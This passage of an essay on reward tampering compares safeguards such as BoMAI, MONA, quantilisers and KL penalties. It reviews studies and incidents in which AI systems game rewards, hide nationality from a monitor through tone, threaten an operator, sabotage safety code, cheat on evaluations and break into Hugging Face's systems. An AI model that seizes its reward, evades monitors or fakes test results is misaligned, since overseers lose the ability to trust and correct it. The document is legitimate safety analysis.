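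Majority voting has the same weakness if the agent can influence most of the people it asks. Everitt and colleagues assume that the corruption in each state is fixed and leave open what happens if the agent can change it.

Everitt and Hutter's constraint offers more protection. Suppose the agent thinks a new way of sorting parcels has a 30% chance of deserving a reward of 1, but a 90% chance of getting one if the agent gives a persuasive speech. The constraint forbids the speech because the two probabilities differ. If the agent were already 90% sure that the method deserved a 1, but expected the supervisor to overlook its merits, the constraint would allow an explanation that raised the chance of her approval to 90%. It would even forbid the agent to use the method without explaining it.

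This works only if the agent treats the supervisor's changed mind as a distortion of her reward. The agent might instead consider a utility function that assigns high value to any state in which she is content, even one where it has talked her out of caring about deliveries. It would then expect a reward of 1 in that state, so the constraint would allow it. To exclude such functions, the designers would have to decide which changes in a person's wishes the agent should respect and which it should treat as tampering.

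## Limiting how far the agent plans and acts

An agent that learns human goals no longer aims to maximise reward. Another approach is to keep the reward maximiser but arrange its situation so that it gains nothing by seizing the reward channel. The simplest attempt is to shorten its horizon.

Suppose the warehouse agent earns 0.8 per step and is certain it could seize its button, but would have to go 20 steps without reward to do it. Afterwards it would get 1 per step. If it counts the next *n* steps, seizing the button is better only if

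$$n - 20 > 0.8n, \quad \text{that is,} \quad n > 100$$

An agent with a horizon of 50 steps would keep working. But if it could seize the button in a single step, doing so would be worthwhile with any horizon above 5 steps. A short horizon therefore protects people only if the agent can't take control within it, and nobody could guarantee that in a warehouse full of network connections.

### The sealed room

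In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter use a physical barrier to keep the promise. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is myopic, meaning that it counts only the rewards of a short, fixed period, here called an episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator:

1. The operator starts an episode, and the door locks.
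2. At each step, the agent prints some text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door early, the agent immediately gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step.
4. The door opens only after the episode has ended.

The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then it has received every reward it is designed to maximize. Taking over the world would therefore not increase those rewards, even if the agent knew exactly how to do it.

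BoMAI explores by sometimes letting a second person, the mentor, choose its actions for a whole episode. The more the agent expects to learn about the world and the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. It has only a finite amount to learn, so these episodes become rarer. The agent never has to "try everything" itself, unlike Cohen's fully exploring agents.

The room alone isn't enough, because the agent acts on its beliefs about the room. When the operator types 0.6, the computer stores 0.6 in a memory cell. BoMAI could conclude that its reward is the number the operator typed or that it is whatever the cell contains. If it concludes the latter, it might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the cell. This second belief is the proximal hypothesis again, and no normal episode would refute it.

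Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter respond by penalizing memory use. Each of BoMAI's hypotheses is a program with limited memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. A program that treats the outside world as frozen during the episode can wait until the episode ends to compute what happened there. A program in which the current rewards depend on outside events has to simulate those events before it can output the rewards, which should take more memory. The prior multiplies a program's weight by a number β, between 0 and 1, for every memory cell it may use during the episode. If β is 1/2 and the second program needs 20 extra cells, its prior weight is about a million times smaller than the first program's, other things being equal.

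### What the two theorems promise

The first theorem shows that, in the long run, BoMAI's expected reward per episode is at least as high as the mentor's. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's way of acting are both among the hypotheses BoMAI considers, which makes the agent require far too much computation to run. Its inventors expect it to do much better than the mentor, because no person learns everything they could from their observations, but they haven't proved this.

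The second theorem is about ambition. As β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, BoMAI plans only with "benign" models, in which an episode's rewards don't depend on anything the agent's actions in that episode cause outside the room. The proof also assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer.

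There is little evidence for the memory assumption. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter looked at a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning programs and found that, among those with above-median scores, memory use rose with the size of the environment, but none of those programs had to model a sealed room and the world around it.

The second theorem also puts no limit on how long the agent takes to become safe. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter argue informally that BoMAI will soon learn that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That seems reasonable only if the agent starts out knowing little about the world.

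A harsh penalty could also slow the agent's learning. If β is 1/1000 and the true model needs ten more cells than a crude one, the true model starts at odds of 10<sup>30</sup> to 1 against, and BoMAI needs enough evidence to overcome those odds before accepting it.

### The operator in the room

The main objection to BoMAI is that the operator who decides its reward sits in front of its screen. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to influence the operator before the door opens, even though it has no reason to affect anything outside the room. Its inventors accept that it would try to provide a convincing solution, which would be correct only to the extent that the operator could tell a correct solution from a faulty one. They don't consider this dangerous, because people who discover a faulty solution can go back and try again. The operator could also use the next episode to ask for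 the best argument against the agent's last proposal. BoMAI would have no reason to defend that proposal, because it would no longer care about the earlier reward.

Limiting how far the agent plans and acts works if people discover the fault before it does serious damage. If a delivery schedule looked efficient but left the drivers no time to sleep, somebody would probably notice within a week, but a fault in the design of a medicine could take years to appear.

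BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by leaving the room and doing nothing. But the operator has to recognise the threat to do this, and people who want to use the agent's work can't ignore everything it tells them. The remaining danger differs from a takeover because any harm outside would be a by-product of getting a high reward, not a step towards controlling future rewards.

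This protection makes the agent much less useful. It can't run an experiment or answer a message from a driver. Every task has to fit into one episode and be judged by the people in the room.

### Judging one step at a time

Even within an episode, BoMAI can use its early answers to prepare the operator for later ones. Farquhar and colleagues call a strategy multi-step reward hacking if it is undesirable and its high reward depends on at least two steps that wouldn't have been enough separately. MONA, the approval method they tested on the programming task, is meant to prevent this. In each situation *s*, the agent follows one rule:

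$$\text{choose } a \text{ to maximise } r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

The term *r<sup>I</sup>* is the immediate reward, and *r<sup>A</sup>* is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can therefore learn to carry out a long plan, but only if the overseer can see the merit of each step.

In one test, an agent on a 4-by-4 grid gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. People want it to push in only one box. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. If the intended route took 5 moves, the agent would earn 0.95, while blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes in 15 moves would earn it 1.85. An ordinary agent with a long enough horizon blocks the camera. A one-step agent has no reason to begin pushing a box towards the camera, because it loses 0.01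 for that move and the overseer doesn't approve of it.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from data that the original researchers released. Ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. When an agent began by always blocking the camera, MONA also removed that behaviour, so it does more than keep an agent from discovering it.

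In these runs, the approval came from a calculation based on perfect play. Heath also tried approval from a trained classifier. His best version produced no reward hacking, but the agent did what people wanted only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed at the task. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent may have needed more training.

Another experiment used a language model to assess invented loan applications. The model first wrote a summary without the applicant's nationality. A monitor checked the summary, and the model then made its decision from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and their nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average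 at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The MONA agent came close to that limit. The ordinary agent exceeded it and almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily when the applicant was English. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary agent's decisions became much less accurate, while the MONA agent's barely changed. The monitor may not be why the ordinary agent learned to hide its reasoning, since in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and the agent still used tone instead.

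MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a further test, Farquhar and colleagues approved a summary if a frozen copy of the model made the right decision from it. The agent learned to sway the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step looks useful to the overseer rather than on the outcome.

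That rule limits what the agent can learn. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A MONA agent would have had trouble learning that move, because an overseer would have rated it poorly. A MONA agent can still outperform people to some extent. If the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

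MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognises each test and returns a memorised answer. Designers have to make the steps small enough to judge, and the right size becomes harder to guess as the agent becomes more capable.

### Picking from the top instead of the very top

Other methods limit how hard the agent optimises, not how far ahead it plans. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which starts with a trusted distribution of plans, such as those a warehouse manager might suggest. It ranks the plans by expected reward, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability.

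Suppose an agent has 1,000 equally likely plans. In one, it seizes the reward button and earns 1 per step. In the other 999, it acts honestly, and the rewards for these plans are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9 per step.

| How the agent picks | Chance of seizing the button | Average reward of the honest plans it might pick |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best plan | 100% | None |
| From the top 1% | 10% | 0.90 |
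| From the top 10% | 1% | 0.88 |
| From the top 50% | 0.2% | 0.80 |
| From all the plans | 0.1% | 0.70 |

A quantiliser can make a bad plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. With *q* at 10%, the agent gives up very little reward, and the risk rises only from 0.1% to 1%. But the risk accumulates over repeated choices and reaches 63% after 100 independent ones. Farquhar and colleagues add that designers would struggle to choose the right *q* and trusted distribution.

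A common way to train language models uses a softer version of the same idea. The agent maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a base policy, usually a model trained to predict human text. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence the agent's actions would give, on average, that the agent had chosen them and not the base policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the standard result:

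$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Here *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) is the base policy's probability for a response *y*, *R*(*y*) is the reward, and β now stands for the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base policy tampers once in 1,000 times, tampering gets a reward of 1, and every other response gets 0.8. If β is 0.1, the trained agent tampers about 0.7% of the time. If β is 0.02, it tampers about 96% of the time. If the base policy gives tampering a probability of exactly 0, the trained agent never tampers, whatever the reward.

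### What an imitation can't rule out

A trustworthy person might have no chance of tampering with the reward, but a program that has learned to imitate her will still give tampering a probability above 0. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an advanced agent could exploit this difference.

The proof considers an ideal imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about how the supervisor acts. For any such hypothesis, a second one can agree with it until some unprecedented event, such as the first time snow falls on the warehouse, and predict that she will maximise reward from then on. The program for the second hypothesis needs extra instructions to recognise snow and search for high-reward plans. If these take 50 bits, the imitator gives the second hypothesis about a quadrillionth of the weight of the first. Years of demonstrations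 without snow don't change this ratio, because both hypotheses predict the same actions until it snows.

When it does snow, an agent regularised to this imitator can start acting as the second hypothesis predicts. The total divergence is at most about 50 bits, however long the agent goes on. Over a million actions, that averages 0.00005 bits per action, which would look like very close imitation. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that these run out extraordinarily slowly.

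The researchers looked for the same effect in a language model, Mixtral. It played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was a sentiment program's score of how positive the student's replies were. With a fixed KL divergence budget of about 29 bits per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student's replies then became empty too, and the sentiment program scored an empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Switching to silence used much of the teacher's budget, but staying silent afterward used little.

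Another language model compared these conversations with ones from the original Mixtral and rated the trained teacher's better in only 11.3% of cases. With a budget of about 14 bits, which still lets training make a behaviour 22,000 times as likely as before, the figure was 15.3%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a worried student with repeated silence.

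The experiment used only a few training runs, and silence is very different from seizing a reward channel. But it does show that an agent can move from human-like to simple, inhuman behaviour for only a small penalty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test their claim that plans for nearly maximal reward are simple to describe.

### Pessimism

A pessimistic agent judges an action by the worst result that any of its plausible hypotheses predicts. If the agent could never remove the sheet of paper from the lens, covering the lens would bring it no reward under the distal hypothesis. The agent therefore keeps working as long as it considers that hypothesis plausible. It may also refuse useful new actions because some plausible hypothesis predicts a bad result.

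Cohen and colleagues propose applying pessimism to imitation. Their imitator keeps every plausible model of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Whatever probability is left over, it uses to ask for help:

| | Route A | Route B | Press the button | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model of the supervisor | 80% | 20% | 0% | – |
| Second model | 70% | 29% | 1% | – |
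| Pessimistic imitator | 70% | 20% | 0% | 10% |

Keeping an agent close to the imitator changes the rule from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". If a correct model of the supervisor is among the plausible ones, the imitator never makes an action more likely than she would, so keeping the agent close to it is at least as strict as keeping the agent close to her.

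The agent must stop and ask whenever the models disagree too much, although an earlier proof shows these requests become rarer over time. A larger problem is that nobody knows how to build a practical version. Training several models and comparing them might help, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility. They expect a working version to be "decently" superhuman at best, since the agent must stay recognisably close to what people do.

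### Forbidding the agents that plan too far

Each of these methods gives up some reward, so a developer who drops the safeguard could end up with a more capable agent. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues therefore turn to the law in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They argue that any sufficiently capable agent that plans over a long period has a reason to deceive people and escape their control, whether or not it was trained with reward. They also think tests are unlikely to reveal this, much as an agent that suspects a test could leave a fake reward button alone. They conclude that governments should forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting to help prevent unlawful development.

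BoMAI would presumably remain legal, since it doesn't plan beyond the episode. Regulators would have difficulty deciding which other agents count as sufficiently capable, because the proposal is based on the assumption that safe tests can't determine this. Controlling resources partly avoids this problem, because regulators can count computer chips without knowing what an agent intends. But they would have to set the limit before anyone knew how much computing power a dangerous agent needs.

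*Position* (2025) shares the concern about existential risk but proposes regulating agents based on the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Regulators could observe these sequences more easily than they could measure how far ahead an agent plans. But the two standards can give different results. A myopic agent could take thousands of actions in a row without any reason to seize its reward channel. A single action, such as giving a person advice, could be the first step in a far-sighted agent's plan to seize it.

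## Do trained AI systems pursue their reward?

AIXI maximises reward by definition, but developers don't write that rule into actual systems. They train a neural network, adjusting it after each attempt to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, and any goals the network has come from this training. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward probably won't be its main goal.

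Turner accepts the argument about AIXI itself. He thinks AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant. But he knows of no reason to think that real systems trained by reinforcement learning become like AIXI as they improve.

### Reward as reinforcement

Turner's first example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "the slice is near my mouth, so take a bite". Few of those thoughts are about reward, so the person mostly becomes better at getting pizza.

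Turner then imagines people training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network is probably representing trash and cans, so each press strengthens its habits of noticing trash and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button drives its training, and it considers pressing the button itself. Doing so would only change its network so that it presses buttons more often. According to Turner, the robot has no reason to want that change unless past training reinforced decisions it made for the sake of reward.

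A calculation for the warehouse shows how this differs from AIXI's way of choosing. Suppose a network can deliver parcels for a reward of 0.8, do nothing for 0, or press its own reward button for 1. In a simple policy-gradient method, the kind of training Turner's essay is about, the average push that training gives to an action *a* is

$$\pi(a)\,\left(R(a) - \bar{R}\right)$$

where *π*(*a*) is how often the network now picks the action, *R*(*a*) is its reward, and *R̄* is the average reward at present. Suppose the network presses the button once in a million choices and otherwise delivers half the time. The average reward is then about 0.4. Delivering gets a push of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and pressing gets 0.000001 × 0.6 = 0.0000006. Training therefore strengthens delivering more than 300,000 times as much, although pressing pays better. AIXI would press as soon as it had worked out the effect,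 whereas this network has to press before training can favour pressing.

If training went on forever, pressing would eventually win, because training would still slightly reinforce it even when the network did almost nothing but deliver. Mathematicians have proved similar convergence results for several learning methods. Turner replies that such proofs assume conditions that don't hold in the real world. An agent that really tried every action, for example, would soon kill itself. If the conditions did hold, he says, your own learning process could force you to cross the world to take cocaine.

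He accepts that a robot that happened to hit the button early in training would become more likely to hit it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do. By then he expects the robot to refuse to press it because, like Omohundro's chess robot, it would judge the change by the goal it already has.

Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks in a footnote that the robot would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values. Turner's robot might therefore seize the reward channel, as AIXI would, but then continue clearing up trash.

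### What training selects for

Training selects networks for high reward, but Turner argues that it need not eventually produce one that wants reward. Turner's example is evolution, which selected people for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on genes they share with relatives. Most people don't pursue that. Selection for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. Suppose an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. An agent that wants reward, one that wants to reach the goal and one that likes red things would all score the same.

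On Hear This Idea, Cohen gave two replies to the comparison with evolution. He expects reinforcement learning to discard lower-reward policies much faster than evolution discards unfit ones. His second reply was that evolution acts only on what happens to real organisms, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world can simulate situations that haven't happened and train the network to do well in them. In the warehouse, it could simulate a future in which the agent can reach the button. An agent that wanted reward would then act differently from one that wanted deliveries, and training would favour the one that wanted reward even though nobody had ever connected the button.

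This reply is weaker against the methods Turner mainly had in mind, which don't use a model of the world to simulate experience. He has considered some methods that do. He thinks his main lessons still apply to them, but he expects the method to affect which values develop. The two are partly making predictions about different kinds of training.

Some of Turner's concessions matter more for recent systems than for his robot. If training covers many kinds of task, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, a habit of thinking about reward can help in all of them, whereas looking for the maze's exit helps only in mazes. He also said in 2022 that he hadn't analysed systems that start out as language models. His robot begins training with no thoughts about reward to reinforce, but a language model has already learned about reinforcement learning from text and can think "this answer will score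 well" from the start. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it on its own.

Human behavior is mixed evidence on whether trained agents pursue their reward. Turner thinks people usually don't wirehead, because they care about other things, such as their dogs. But he also thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat it and feel no pleasure. He expects trained agents to value reward too, but less than other things.

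### Cohen's version of reward

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove its pleasant associations. Cohen also suggests avoiding the word, but he thinks this makes the danger clearer. He uses "reward" to mean any observation that an agent treats as information about its goal, such as the score in an unfamiliar video game. The observation has to reach the agent through some physical process, so the agent can interfere with that process. For example, a chat assistant might come to treat the words "perfect, that's great" as the only sign of success. It could then try to control what its microphone picks up.

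Some of the disagreement is therefore about words. According to Cohen, saying that a chess program "just wants to win" means the same thing as saying that it firmly believes reward comes from winning. Cohen's agent weighs the distal hypothesis against the proximal one, whereas Turner's robot isn't looking for reward under either.

The rest of the disagreement is about whether a very capable agent can have a settled goal. Cohen questions whether an agent could collect reward far better than any person "without trying". He imagines an agent trained in games where it must reach a star that is always on the right, then given a new game where the star is on the left. A capable agent would try either going right or going to the star and see whether it got any reward, but an agent that was certain it should go right would keep failing. Cohen therefore expects capable agents to stay uncertain about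 their goals, and an uncertain agent might also test the button.

But an agent can use feedback without wanting it. Someone who wants to beat a game already knows what she wants. She watches the score closely because it shows how well her methods work, so a score she typed in herself is no use to her. Cohen's argument is more convincing for an agent that has to learn what counts as success while it acts than for one that has delivered parcels for its whole existence and has less left to learn about its goal.

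It also matters whether the system is still learning. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes agents whose training ends before deployment from agents that, like people, keep learning as they act. The first kind may have no reward to seize once deployed. If it tampers with anything, it will probably tamper with whatever it learned to care about during training, such as a test score or a user's approval.

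### The premise in dispute

The universal-agent argument needs an agent that chooses actions for the reward it will receive, that can discover how its reward reaches it, and that can take control and keep it. Turner doesn't need to dispute the agent's ability to discover the channel or to seize it. He denies that training reliably produces an agent that chooses for the sake of reward. The predictions differ once a system could safely take control:

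| What training has produced | What it does with access to its reward | What it does afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A system that wants reward | Takes control | Stops serving people and protects its reward |
| A system that wants the task done | Leaves the reward alone, or takes control to avoid retraining | Carries on with the task as it understands it |
| A system that wants to pass the check | Fakes a pass where that is easier than the work | Works only where it can't fake a pass |

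Turner calls a system a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Most reported cheating doesn't show whether a system meets this definition, because a model that fakes a passed test gets both the pass and, in training, the reward that comes with it. Either could explain why it cheated.

### Language models that cheat

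Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether a language model that learns to game its reward in minor ways will go on to tamper with the reward itself. They trained the model on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. At first it could gain reward by agreeing with a user's politics, and later by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. It edited that code in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials, while a comparison model without this training never did in 100,000.

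The model had therefore extended its habit of gaming to its own reward, which nobody had trained it to alter. But a system that pursued reward above all and understood the code should have edited that code nearly every time, and this model did so in well under 1% of trials. The model is old, so the low rate is weak evidence about current ones. Each trial was also a single short episode, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model would give up useful work after gaining lasting control of its reward.

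In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a language model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real training tasks that were vulnerable to them. The model learned to get its programs marked as correct without solving the problems. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in tests that had nothing to do with programming rewards. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

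Sabotage brought the model no reward, so a simple desire for reward doesn't explain it. The researchers also prevented most of the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, even though it cheated just as much and was still rewarded for it. This supports one part of Turner's argument, since the same rewards for the same cheating produced quite different systems, depending on how the model understood what it was doing. It gives less support to his optimism about the result, because the model became a less trustworthy helper, though it hadn't stopped work to enjoy a reward it controlled.

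In a more recent case, from June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on its evaluation tasks. METR did not consider its estimate of the model's abilities robust. Cheating in an evaluation looks most like the behaviour of a system trying to pass. It gets a task marked as complete but gives the system no lasting control of the reward used in its training.

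A more serious incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. In an August report, METR concluded that they seemed to be trying more to understand how the test's scorer worked than to steal the answers.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to what Cohen predicts, because the agents worked hard to find out what their success depended on. But agents that only wanted to pass would have the same reason to study the scorer. To tell these motives apart, someone would have to offer the agents a high score that they knew would be thrown out, and see whether they still wanted it. OpenAI moved to contain the agents after tracing the attack to them, so nobody found out what they would have done with a scorer they controlled.

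### Agents that can reward themselves

Two experiments deliberately gave agents control of their reward. Africa and Ting, who let language models grade their own answers, compared three arrangements. In the first, an outside measure set the reward and the model gave no grade. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect. In the third, the model's grade became the reward. On the summarising task, the average grade exceeded the measured accuracy by about 0.92 when it set the reward and by about 0.55 when it had no effect.

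So models overrated their summaries considerably even when they gained nothing from a high grade, and control of the reward added about 0.37 to the overrating. They overrated their work less where the right answer was clearer. When they had to say whether a film review was positive, the grades that set the reward were only about 0.20 too high.

Both sides can explain this result. A system that wanted reward would give itself top marks, but a system that didn't would end up doing the same, because it already gave high grades fairly often and training strengthened whatever came before a high reward. Once a model always awards itself a 1, right and wrong answers earn the same reward, so training no longer favors either. That may be why one model kept doing arithmetic well.

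Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a reward that has an upper limit. In a small simulated world, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It got a reward for reaching the goal, and more for getting there quickly. It also had three "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need *h* started at 0.5 and grew over time. The agent's total drive *D* was the sum of the squares of the needs, and it received extra reward for reducing it:

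$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$$

Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, so the total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive. The starting drive was 3 × 0.5<sup>2</sup> = 0.75, so the agent could receive at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer then added an action that set all three needs to zero at once.

A good maximiser would still have reached the goal when it could reset its needs. On each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, the agent could get a total reward of at least 1.46 by using the reset once or twice and also reaching the goal. But agents trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, learned to reach the goal in only 2 of 80 runs when the reset was available, compared with 71 of 80 when it wasn't. In a second task, the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. The agents that could reset their needs collected about 0.7, less than half of what they could have collected.

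Metoyer warns against reading this as agents giving up their work for an easy reward, since most of these agents never became useful in the first place. Their choices stayed close to random throughout training, and some used the reset less often than a random agent would. The agent had partly learned the task in only 7 of the 77 runs where it came across the goal and later failed. Metoyer's untested explanation is that even random behaviour resets the needs often enough to collect nearly all the relief, and the frequent small rewards then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

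The agents didn't pursue reward the way AIXI would, since AIXI would have reached the goal and collected twice as much reward. But easy access to reward still kept them from completing the task in nearly every run. In the main setting, agents with only the task reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs raised this to 20, and adding the reset as well reduced it to 1. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored all 20 successes, while a penalty of 0.01 raised the number only to 3. Designers may therefore have to guard a reward channel even if Turner is right that their system doesn't pursue reward. The experiment covers two small tasks and one learning method, so it's hard to say how far this extends.

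### The full pattern

None of these studies or incidents shows the full pattern that the universal-agent argument predicts, in which a system serves people well for a long time, gains control of its reward, and then stops serving them. Africa and Ting's models controlled their reward from the start. Most of Metoyer's agents never learned to serve people. The cheating language models faked results on particular tasks without gaining control of their reward as a whole.

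Trazzi's small simulation comes closest to the predicted behavior, since its agent served the shopkeeper before turning on him. But training had directly reinforced the attack, whereas according to the universal-agent argument, a system could work out for itself that such an attack would benefit it and act on that the first time.

None of the systems described here had secure control of its reward, so the lack of a clear case is not strong evidence against the argument. It would be if many capable systems had held such control and kept working. A fair test would take a system that had learned useful work while it could not control its reward, then give it a staged opportunity to do so, such as the disconnected reward button. The test would also have to offer a choice between finishing a task for no reward and getting the reward with the task unfinished, because a system that wants reward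 would choose differently from one that wants the task done.
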